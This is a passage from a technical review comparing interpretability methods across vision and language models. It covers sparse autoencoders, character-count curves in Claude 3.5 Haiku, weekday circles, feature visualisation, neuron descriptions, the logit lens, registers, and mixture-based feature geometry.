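Neurons that respond to several unrelated things were an obstacle in language models too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They first tried to prevent superposition by training models in which very few neurons could be active at once, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

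A small example explains why. Suppose four equally common features each predict a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among the other three. If it responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens. The average losses are

$$\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82\qquad\text{and}\qquad\ln 2\approx0.69,$$

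so training favours the neuron with two meanings. Image classifiers usually have the same kind of loss, so this argument should apply to them as well.

Bricken and colleagues then trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the neurons' activations. One researcher rated neurons and latents for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median score for neurons was 0, which meant he couldn't even guess what they represented. The median for latents was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of foreign languages, so a researcher who looked only at neurons would have missed the Arabic feature.

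Research on vision models predicted that neurons responding to several unrelated features would be an obstacle, but not how severe it would be. Many units in InceptionV1 are understandable on their own, but the typical neuron in this language model was not, even though features are most likely to align with neurons in the hidden layer of an MLP. The difference may be due to text, but it may also be due to the model's size, because training strongly favors using each neuron for several features when there are only 512 of them.

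To find out whether the latents recur, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from different random weights and trained a separate SAE on it. They matched each latent with the most similar one in the other model. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for matched neurons. Some of this difference could arise because each latent had thousands of possible matches, while each neuron had only 512. The two models also had the same design and training data. Even two untrained networks might share latents for single words, like the one for "Stark".

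Other evidence makes that explanation less likely to be complete. Matched latents tended to help predict the same tokens, which an untrained network could not do. Bricken and colleagues also recognised features that researchers had reported in models with other designs, including one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Like the comparison of curve detectors in four networks, this one was informal and used familiar examples.

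### Concept vectors

TCAV, the method that did best on Yang and Kim's pasted objects, dates from 2018. To study stripes, a researcher collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The concept vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. If $h(x)$ is the layer's activation for picture $x$, and $F$ computes the score for "zebra" from it, TCAV calculates

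$$S(x)=\frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(h(x)+\alpha v\big)\Big|_{\alpha=0}=\nabla F\big(h(x)\big)\cdot v .$$

The method measures how a tiny step towards "stripes" changes the zebra score. The final result is the share of zebra pictures for which the step raises the score.

Both halves of the procedure are now common on language models. The classifier is called a probe, and steering adds a large multiple of $v$ instead of calculating the effect of a tiny one. Bricken and colleagues point out that researchers had already found meaningful directions in word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language systems used to represent words. The idea of looking for such directions therefore did not come only from vision.

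The main weakness of probing, that a probe can find information without showing how the model represents it, carried over too. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, represents the number of characters since the last line break along a curve. A linear probe for this count still explained 98.5% of the variance, which on its own would suggest a straight line. The researchers had started with probes and made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

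### Counting characters in a line

That curve is the closest known counterpart in language models to InceptionV1's curve detectors. Many documents, such as emails and court rulings, limit the width of their lines. To predict where a line will break, a model has to count the characters already on it, but its input is a list of tokens that doesn't include their lengths.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Like drawn curves, this text let the experimenters control the property they were testing. They found ten latents that respond to overlapping ranges of the number of characters so far in the line, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count rises. The researchers had not been able to tell such latents apart by reading the passages that activated them, and the differences became clear only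 on the artificial text.

The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A single dimension would either put neighbouring counts too close together or require enormous activations, while 150 separate dimensions would be wasteful.

Suppose a line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. The model decides whether to break the line in three steps:

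1. Several attention heads (separate parts of an attention step) add up the lengths of the tokens, which places the count at 42 on its curve.
2. The line width has a curve of its own. Other heads rotate one curve against the other so that they respond strongly when the count is a little below the width. Each head has a different offset, and together they indicate that eight characters remain.
3. The model compares this with the length of the word it expects next. The word "aluminum", with its space and full stop, needs ten characters, so the model breaks the line.

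To test this account, the researchers changed the count without changing the text. They replaced the activation $a$ with

$$a'=a-\mu_{42}+\mu_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation for count $c$. Making this change in the six dimensions alone was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. When they deleted those dimensions, the model's predictions became much worse only where a line break came next. They also found that inserting "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, distracted the attention heads and disrupted the line break.

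Researchers had already seen some of the details in a vision model. Latents for nearby counts have similar directions, those for more distant counts have opposed directions, and those for counts even further apart are slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues note that Olah had predicted this rippling pattern and that Gorton then observed it in InceptionV1's curve detectors. Gurnee and colleagues also produced ripples in a simulation of points crowded onto a sphere, so ripples may occur whenever a network fits many values into a few dimensions. If so, the vision result carried over because the geometry doesn't depend on what the network processes.

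In Claude 3.5 Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into very similar ranges, although some latents also split by line width. Michaud and colleagues had worried that larger SAEs would keep subdividing a continuous feature, but that did not happen here.

Evidence from other models is mixed on how general the finding is. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that a small transformer trained to break lines develops such a curve fairly suddenly, as its predictions become accurate. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* looked for similar curves in Gemma-2 and Qwen3 on four other tasks. They appeared when the model could compute the quantity from individual tokens, but not reliably when it had to combine information from several positions. For indentation, the rotation was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3 than in Gemma-2, so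 the way a model uses a curve seems to depend on its design. The simulated fly networks are another reason not to assume that a finding in one model holds in others.

### Weekdays in a circle

Weekdays are an earlier and better-known example, but the original interpretation has held up less well. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped SAE latents with similar directions and plotted what each group represented. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group's plot showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and another showed the same for months.

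Models were asked 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. These models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and moving the day to another point on it in an early layer changed their answers almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation for that word. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, so having the circle isn't enough for a model to calculate with it.

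Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to work out dates. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The same 28 neurons help with months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The circle stores the day or month, but the model doesn't add by moving around it, so inferring the method of calculation from the shape would have been a mistake. The Circuits researchers avoided this mistake with curves by reading the weights.

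It is also doubtful that the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the model represented time between the days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts for clock times, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Weather phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

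Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the model's representation of the day halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. When they moved steadily around the circle in an early layer, the output changed in seven steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. They add that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might give a different result.

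The curve detectors correctly suggested that language models would have families of related features in a sensible order. They were a poor guide to what lies between the members of a family, because curve angle is continuous and some families in language models, such as the days of the week, represent discrete values. Character count is more like curve angle because it has many closely spaced values that the model needs to distinguish.

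### Feature visualisation with words

Feature visualisation carried over badly. On an image $x$, the optimiser repeatedly applies

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla f(x),$$

where $f$ is the activation of the chosen unit and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Every step produces another picture that someone can look at.

A language model first looks up each token in a table of perhaps 50,000 fixed vectors. The optimiser can follow the gradient from a token's vector $e_t$ to a new vector. The new vector may activate the unit strongly, but it will almost never be in the table, so nobody can read it as a token.

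Rounding to the nearest word doesn't solve the problem. After a small step, the nearest word is usually the original one. A large step may reach a different word, but the gradient is only accurate near $e_t$, so the activation may fall. Trying every combination is impossible, because even 12 tokens allow more than $10^{56}$ prompts. According to *ContextBench* (2025), early attempts to get around these difficulties had partial success on smaller models.

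Later methods use the gradient $g$ only to choose promising words. The estimated activation after replacing token $t$ with token $v$ is

$$f_{\text{new}}\approx f_{\text{old}}+(e_v-e_t)\cdot g .$$

The program ranks replacements by this estimate, runs the model on some of the top-ranked ones and keeps those that actually increase the activation. The technique comes from research on prompts that make language models misbehave. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) extended it to search for prompts that offer the best trade-offs between activation and fluency.

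Fluency matters because an unrestricted search can produce gibberish that activates a latent without revealing what it detects. One way to combine the two aims, given in *ADAPT* (2026), is to minimise

$$-f(t)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}H_i ,$$

where $H_i$ measures how surprising the language model finds each of the $n$ tokens in prompt $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of fluency.

In *ADAPT*, three raters judged optimised prompts for 60 latents and found the new method's prompts significantly more interpretable than those from the alternatives. However, the raters had already seen a description of each latent and the passages that activated it most, so they could recognise a pattern they might not have worked out from the prompt alone. A forced-choice test, like the one Borowski and colleagues used for images, would be harder.

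Researchers could have predicted this failure without an experiment, because the technique relied on a property that text lacks. The loss may also be smaller than it seems, because even for image units, photographs helped people more than optimised pictures did. Ordinary passages might therefore have been the better choice for language models anyway.

### Written descriptions of neurons

Automatic descriptions of single neurons also did poorly on language models. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored best on GPT-4's own check.

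They wrote sentences that fitted each neuron's description, with help from a language model, and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the words that fitted, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the words that activated the neurons. One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence but did activate in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

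GPT-4's check had missed such errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. For example, a description might mention the years 2000 and 2001 when the neuron responds only to 2000. If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the five random passages will reveal the mistake only about 0.05% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues later found the same fault in scores for image units.

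Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as described. For a neuron described as representing years, they could take its activation from a prompt about one year and insert it into a prompt asking which year comes after another. The answer should then change, but they found no evidence of such effects. The descriptions could still be right, because a single neuron may represent years but have too little influence to change an answer.

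Vision researchers had some warning of these problems. A curve detector had looked like a clock detector, and people had rejected some of the automatically generated names in Bau and colleagues' study. But much of the stronger evidence on images came after 2023, so it serves more to confirm the result for language models than to predict it.

Describing SAE latents instead of neurons helps, but doesn't solve the problem. Bricken and colleagues had Claude use descriptions to judge which next tokens a latent or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) found that automatic descriptions sometimes failed to match the behaviour of latents that track position in a line. These latents are particularly hard to describe from examples because the passages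 that activate them may have nothing in common except their position in the line.

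## Language-model methods applied to vision models

Researchers developed many newer interpretability techniques on language models and then tried them on vision transformers. Because the same method runs on two networks of similar design, we can compare the results directly. If a technique behaves differently on images, the reason can help us judge which image results to trust for text.

### Sparse autoencoders on patches

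In 2025, Joseph and other developers of the Prisma library reported that the SAEs they trained on CLIP needed 500 or more active latents per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token for GPT-2 Small. A picture that CLIP processes as 50 tokens (49 patches and the class token) would therefore need at least 25,000 activations, although the same latent may be active on many patches. A 50-token passage in GPT-2 Small would need between 600 and 3,700.

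One possible explanation is that a patch contains more information than a token. A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels consists of $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ numbers, or about 24,600 bits at eight bits each. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes fewer than 16 bits. But this comparison exaggerates the difference, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and a language model's vector for a token also holds information about earlier tokens.

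Alternatively, these SAEs may describe CLIP poorly. CLIP's running vectors contain 768 numbers, so a code with 500 active entries is hardly simpler than the vector it describes. If so, each active latent is less likely to represent a separate feature.

Vision models don't always need such dense codes. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2. It explained more than 88% of the variance using an average of only eight latents per token. The two results involve different networks and SAE designs, and an SAE may need many more latents to capture the last few per cent of the variance. A fair comparison of images and text would hold reconstruction quality constant.

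The other difference was that replacing CLIP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction sometimes lowered CLIP's loss. This is a problem for a common measure of how much an SAE has captured,

$$\frac{L_{\text{deleted}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{deleted}}-L_{\text{original}}},$$

where the three losses come from deleting the activations, replacing them with the reconstruction, and leaving them alone. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, but one that improves the model scores more than 1 even though it has changed the computation. The SAE may have removed noise that was hurting CLIP. Or, if its training pictures resembled the test pictures more closely than CLIP's did, it may have adapted CLIP to the test. Training the SAE on a different collection of pictures would help separate these explanations.

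SAEs on patches have also shown one way that heatmaps can mislead. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, Fel and colleagues found that one of the three most important latents was active almost everywhere except on the animal. They call these "Elsewhere" latents. Hiding the animal switched the latent off, so it depended on the animal, not the background. Someone who saw only the activation map might conclude that the network uses the grass to recognise rabbits. The same mistake is possible with text, because attention can carry information about one word to the position of another.

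### Reading patches with the logit lens

Joseph applied the logit lens to a vision transformer by feeding each patch's vector at some layer to the classifier's final step, which normally receives only the class token. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, this labeled the patches on the cat "cat" and those on the toilet "toilet". The labels formed a rough map of the objects, although the network had been trained only to give each image a single label.

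The lens can also show how a prediction develops. For another picture of a cat, it predicted a dog just before the ninth block and a cat only just before the tenth. Earlier predictions are harder to interpret. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) found that patches increasingly align with the correct class from early stages of the network. These findings are compatible because the score for "cat" can rise through many layers before it exceeds the score for every other label.

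A list of 1,000 labels is also poorly suited to describing early layers, which respond to things like colours and edges. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) therefore turned activations into pictures. They used a version of CLIP whose output feeds an image generator, and gave the generator the activations from each of CLIP's 48 layers. The pictures began to resemble the input only around layer 30. When other researchers had done this with networks that process captions, they got meaningful pictures from the first layer. The difference is probably because a text token starts as a recognisable word, while an image patch starts as a set of pixel values.

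That method worked poorly for single attention heads. To isolate a head's direct contribution, Takatsuki and colleagues also ran the network on random noise. If $x$ is the head's output for the picture and $x^*$ its output for the noise, they replaced $x^*$ with

$$x_{\text{new}}=x^*+100\,(x-x^*)$$

and held all later attention and MLP outputs at their values for the noise. The generator then drew the result.

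They tested the drawings by pasting a flower over photographs and removing the heads whose drawings showed a flower. This moved CLIP's output back towards its output for the original photograph, almost as far as when they chose heads by measuring the effect of removing each one. Removing the same number of other heads had a smaller effect, so the drawings helped identify heads that mattered. But multiplying the difference by 100 can alter what it represents, and an image generator may add details of its own.

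### Circuits in a vision transformer

Tracing a circuit through a vision transformer is harder than in many language-model studies because one image produces hundreds of tokens, while those studies often use prompts of only a few. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains SAEs on the residual stream at each layer and looks for connections between latents in neighbouring layers, without tracing the attention steps between them. It simplifies the problem by averaging each latent's activation over all the image patches.

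The importance of a connection from latent $u$ to a later latent $d$ is approximately

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u'),$$

where $m$ is the score for the class and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$. The last factor is how far $u$ is from its usual value, and the other two measure how much that difference affects $d$ and how much $d$ affects the score. Starting from the latents that matter most in the last layer, the method works back towards the pixels and keeps the strongest connections.

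In the circuit for a Granny Smith apple, the early layers contained latents for green. Latents for round shapes appeared in layer 6, latents for round fruit by layer 8, and one specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. The researchers named the latents by hand, labelling 200 per layer in three networks, about 6,600 in all. In a separate blind test, they and 16 people from outside the field found latents more interpretable than single neurons in every layer. Latents in the middle layers were the hardest to understand, and some represented things like the narrow space between two objects.

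To test the circuits, the researchers replaced every latent outside a circuit with its median value and measured how much of the class score remained. They did this for 1,500 photographs and averaged over circuits of different sizes.

| Circuit | Supervised vision transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random latents | 30% | 28% | 27% |
| Existing language-model approach | 65% | 59% | 51% |
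| Final method | 94% | 85% | 82% |

Much of the improvement came from correcting the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. Evaluating the existing approach without this correction would have underestimated how well circuits of latents can explain these networks. The gradient problem may be less serious in language models, so the existing approach might still work there even if it failed on vision models.

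The random circuits are an easy baseline to beat, and a high score doesn't show that the human names are right. The circuits can also include an error term for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. This term was among the important contributors in one circuit, for a latent that responds to the left side of objects.

Better evidence comes from classes where classifiers are known to rely on a misleading feature. For example, freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and earlier work found that classifiers treat graffiti as a sign of a freight car. The researchers traced the circuit for one photograph from each of seven such classes and found the misleading feature every time. They then removed the latent for that feature and tested whether the network could distinguish pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading feature. The average score rose from 0.854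 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance, and overall accuracy barely changed. Removing each latent also helped with other pictures of its class, so the latents contributed to the mistake generally.

The networks also contained curve detectors. In the supervised transformer, latents in an early layer responded to drawn curves at particular angles, and together they covered every angle. Their circuit resembled the one in InceptionV1, where colour-contrast detectors feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors. This strengthens the claim in *Zoom In* that similar features recur across networks, because the paper's examples all came from convolutional networks. But the transformer also learned from photographs, so the result is weaker evidence about models trained on text.

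One early latent detected L-shaped corners that fit within a single patch but missed the same corners when they were split between patches. Language models may have a similar limitation when a word is split into several tokens.

### Registers and attention sinks

Large vision transformers and language models both develop a few tokens that have very large activations and attract much of the attention, though researchers did not design either to do so. In language models these tokens are called *attention sinks*, and the first token of the text is often one of them. In vision transformers they tend to be patches with little content, such as plain sky. Darcet and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding a few blank tokens, called *registers*, to the input lets the large activations occur there instead of in the patches.

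The usual explanation for the attention is the same in both cases. An attention head combines vectors $v_j$ from the tokens it can see:

$$y=\sum_j\alpha_j v_j,\qquad \alpha_j\ge0,\qquad \sum_j\alpha_j=1.$$

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it can't set them all to zero when it has nothing useful to contribute. It can instead put nearly all its weight on a token whose $v_j$ is close to zero, which makes its output close to zero too. The first token of a text is convenient for this because every later token can attend to it. A vision transformer has no equivalent position, so its heads use plain patches instead.

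In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found hundreds of latents that were active only on registers, compared with just one that was active only on the class token. Some of the register latents responded to properties of the whole picture, such as its lighting, motion blur or wide-angle lens distortion. Registers would not need to contain so much information if they were only a place to put unwanted attention.

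High-norm tokens can distort interpretability results on both vision and language models. An SAE minimises squared error, so a vector ten times as long as the others can count a hundred times as much in training. In a vision transformer without registers, a patch of sky may also hold information about the whole scene, and a heatmap would then highlight the sky for no visible reason. Joseph suggested adding registers to see how they change the logit lens maps. High-norm tokens arise at least partly from how attention works, so methods for handling them in vision models have a good chance of working in language models.

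### Image tokens inside a language model

In some models, a vision transformer turns an image into vectors, a small network called a projector converts them into the format of a language model's tokens, and the language model processes them together with the text. Researchers can then apply a tool made for text to an image whose contents they can see.

*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) connected a vision model to a language model with a simple projector and found a mismatch between image and text representations in the early layers, where a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on text reconstructed image tokens poorly. It reconstructed them better in the last layers. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern in two Gemma models, but in Llama 3.1 8B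 the image tokens never came to resemble text.

Kravets and colleagues then changed the projector's training so that, besides rewarding good answers about pictures, it penalised image tokens that the text SAE reconstructed badly. The SAE's latents already had written labels, so the researchers didn't have to label any visual features. With DINOv2 and the smaller Gemma model, the change roughly tripled the share of cases in which at least one of the three strongest latents matched something in the picture.

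They also checked whether the token that most activated a latent such as "cat" was on the cat, and tried to change the image information the language model received. To replace a cat with a dog, they added the SAE's "dog" direction to the patches on the cat. Each of 100 edits scored 2 if it worked without adding false details, 1 if it worked but added some, and 0 if it failed.

| Vision network | Strongest token on the object | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
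|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93% | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 70% | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 20% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| DINOv2 without the SAE penalty | – | 0.22 | 0.06 |

I-JEPA learns by predicting the content of hidden parts of an image. The best methods that edited CLIP directly, using SAEs trained on images, scored 1.06 for removal and 0.99 for replacement.

CLIP did worst, at 20%, even though it was trained with captions and DINOv2 never saw any text. That score would be no better than chance if the objects' outlines typically filled a fifth of the picture. Kravets and colleagues think CLIP did worst because it only has to match whole pictures to captions, so it can discard information about where things are. Joseph had pointed out that CLIP's shared space for images and text makes some labelling methods work unusually well, but here preserving location mattered more than having learned from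 language.

The edits are good evidence that the labels correspond to something the language model uses. Adding the word "dog" would not by itself explain the result, because the same edit nearly always failed without the SAE penalty. But the penalty trained the image tokens to fit the SAE, so the SAE's success doesn't mean that it would explain a model trained without the penalty. Removal was also imprecise. When the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person sitting there instead.

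*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) changed the method of interpreting image tokens without changing the models. The logit lens compares an image token with the language model's output vocabulary, and a related method compares it with the input vocabulary. LatentLens instead compares it with the vectors the language model produces for words in context, taken from nearly 3 million captions. For an image patch showing a clock tower, the closest match might be the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

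GPT-5 judged whether at least one of each image token's five closest matches fitted the picture, and its judgments agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 examples. Averaged over 15 models, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% with the input vocabulary and 24% with the logit lens. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues assembled, the logit lens stayed below 25% in the lower layers. Someone who used only the logit lens would have concluded that most image tokens have no readable meaning until late in the network.

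Part of the problem is that the logit lens predicts the next word. On images of written text, it sometimes gave a continuation of the word shown, while LatentLens gave the word itself. The choice of layer is also part of the problem, because image tokens entering the language model most resembled text representations from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. The earlier finding of a mismatch came from comparing image tokens with a text SAE at the same layer, so the tokens may have been closer to language than that comparison suggested.

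The 68% may still be too high, because a match counted even if it described something elsewhere in the picture or was only conceptually related to the patch. The captions describe visual scenes, so common words such as "wall" or "sky" could often fit by chance. Comparing each token's words with an unrelated picture would measure how often this happens. Krojer and colleagues also didn't test whether the meanings they found affect the model's answers.

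In language models too, a reading can fail because of a flaw in the method. The logit lens is less reliable in the early layers of ordinary language models, but it is harder to check what a vector means there than it is for an image token, where anyone can look at the patch and see that it shows a clock.

### Directions, regions and mixtures

Most of these methods assume that a feature is a direction, and that moving further along it means more of the feature. Fel and colleagues began their study of DINOv2 with this assumption but found several results that fit it poorly.

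The SAE's directions were more clustered than random ones, whereas a network storing as many separate features as possible should spread them out. Some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, pointed in almost opposite directions. Three latents were active across the entire dataset and represented position, so that part of the code was not sparse. Within a single picture, the patch representations formed a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers removed position information.

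Some of this could come from the SAE, which requires every direction to be an average of real activations. Averages of similar activations tend to point in similar directions. The smoothness is harder to explain this way because it was measured on the activations themselves.

They propose that a token is a sum of mixtures. A patch might be mostly "rabbit" within a region of animals, "brown" within a region of colours and "fluffy" within a region of textures. In symbols,

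$$x=\sum_{i\in S}\sum_j z_{ij}\,a_{ij},\qquad z_{ij}\ge0,\qquad \sum_j z_{ij}=1,$$

where $S$ is the small set of regions in use and the $a_{ij}$ are the landmarks of region $i$. The weights within each region add up to one, so a patch can't become more and more rabbit-like without limit. Once it reaches the rabbit landmark, pushing further takes it away from anything the network normally represents. This might explain why steering language models often stops working when researchers push too hard.

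Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They rebuilt the patches of each image from mixtures of about ten landmarks at least as accurately as the SAE did, but they chose new landmarks for each image, while the SAE had to use one dictionary for all images. They also found that straight lines between tokens quickly left the area where real tokens lie. However, a straight line between two points in a sum of mixtures from fixed regions stays inside that sum. The result therefore fits the proposal only if the tokens use different regions or real tokens occupy just part of the available space.

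If the proposal is right, activations from one layer may not be enough to identify the features. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of three line segments but also of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, so someone who sees only the hexagon can't tell which shapes produced it. Researchers would also need to look at the attention weights and earlier layers.

It is unclear whether this finding also applies to language models. The smoothness may well be specific to images, since neighbouring patches often show the same surface while neighbouring words can be unrelated. DINOv2's training also compares pictures with a large set of learned prototypes, which would encourage mixtures around landmarks, and most language models have no such training goal.

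The argument from attention applies to both vision and language models. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the outputs of several heads are added together, so any transformer produces sums of weighted averages. However, the proposal requires fixed landmarks, whereas the vectors being averaged change with every picture or sentence. The MLP steps also don't produce averages. The argument therefore shows that a language model could have this structure, but not that training produces it.

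Language models contain some features that a single direction describes badly, including the curve for character counts and the circle formed by the days of the week. These examples are reason enough to take the warning seriously, though they don't show that language models represent things as sums of mixtures. Researchers could measure how much of the warning applies to language models by fitting one fixed set of landmarks to many images and another to many texts, then comparing each with an SAE that uses the same number of active entries.
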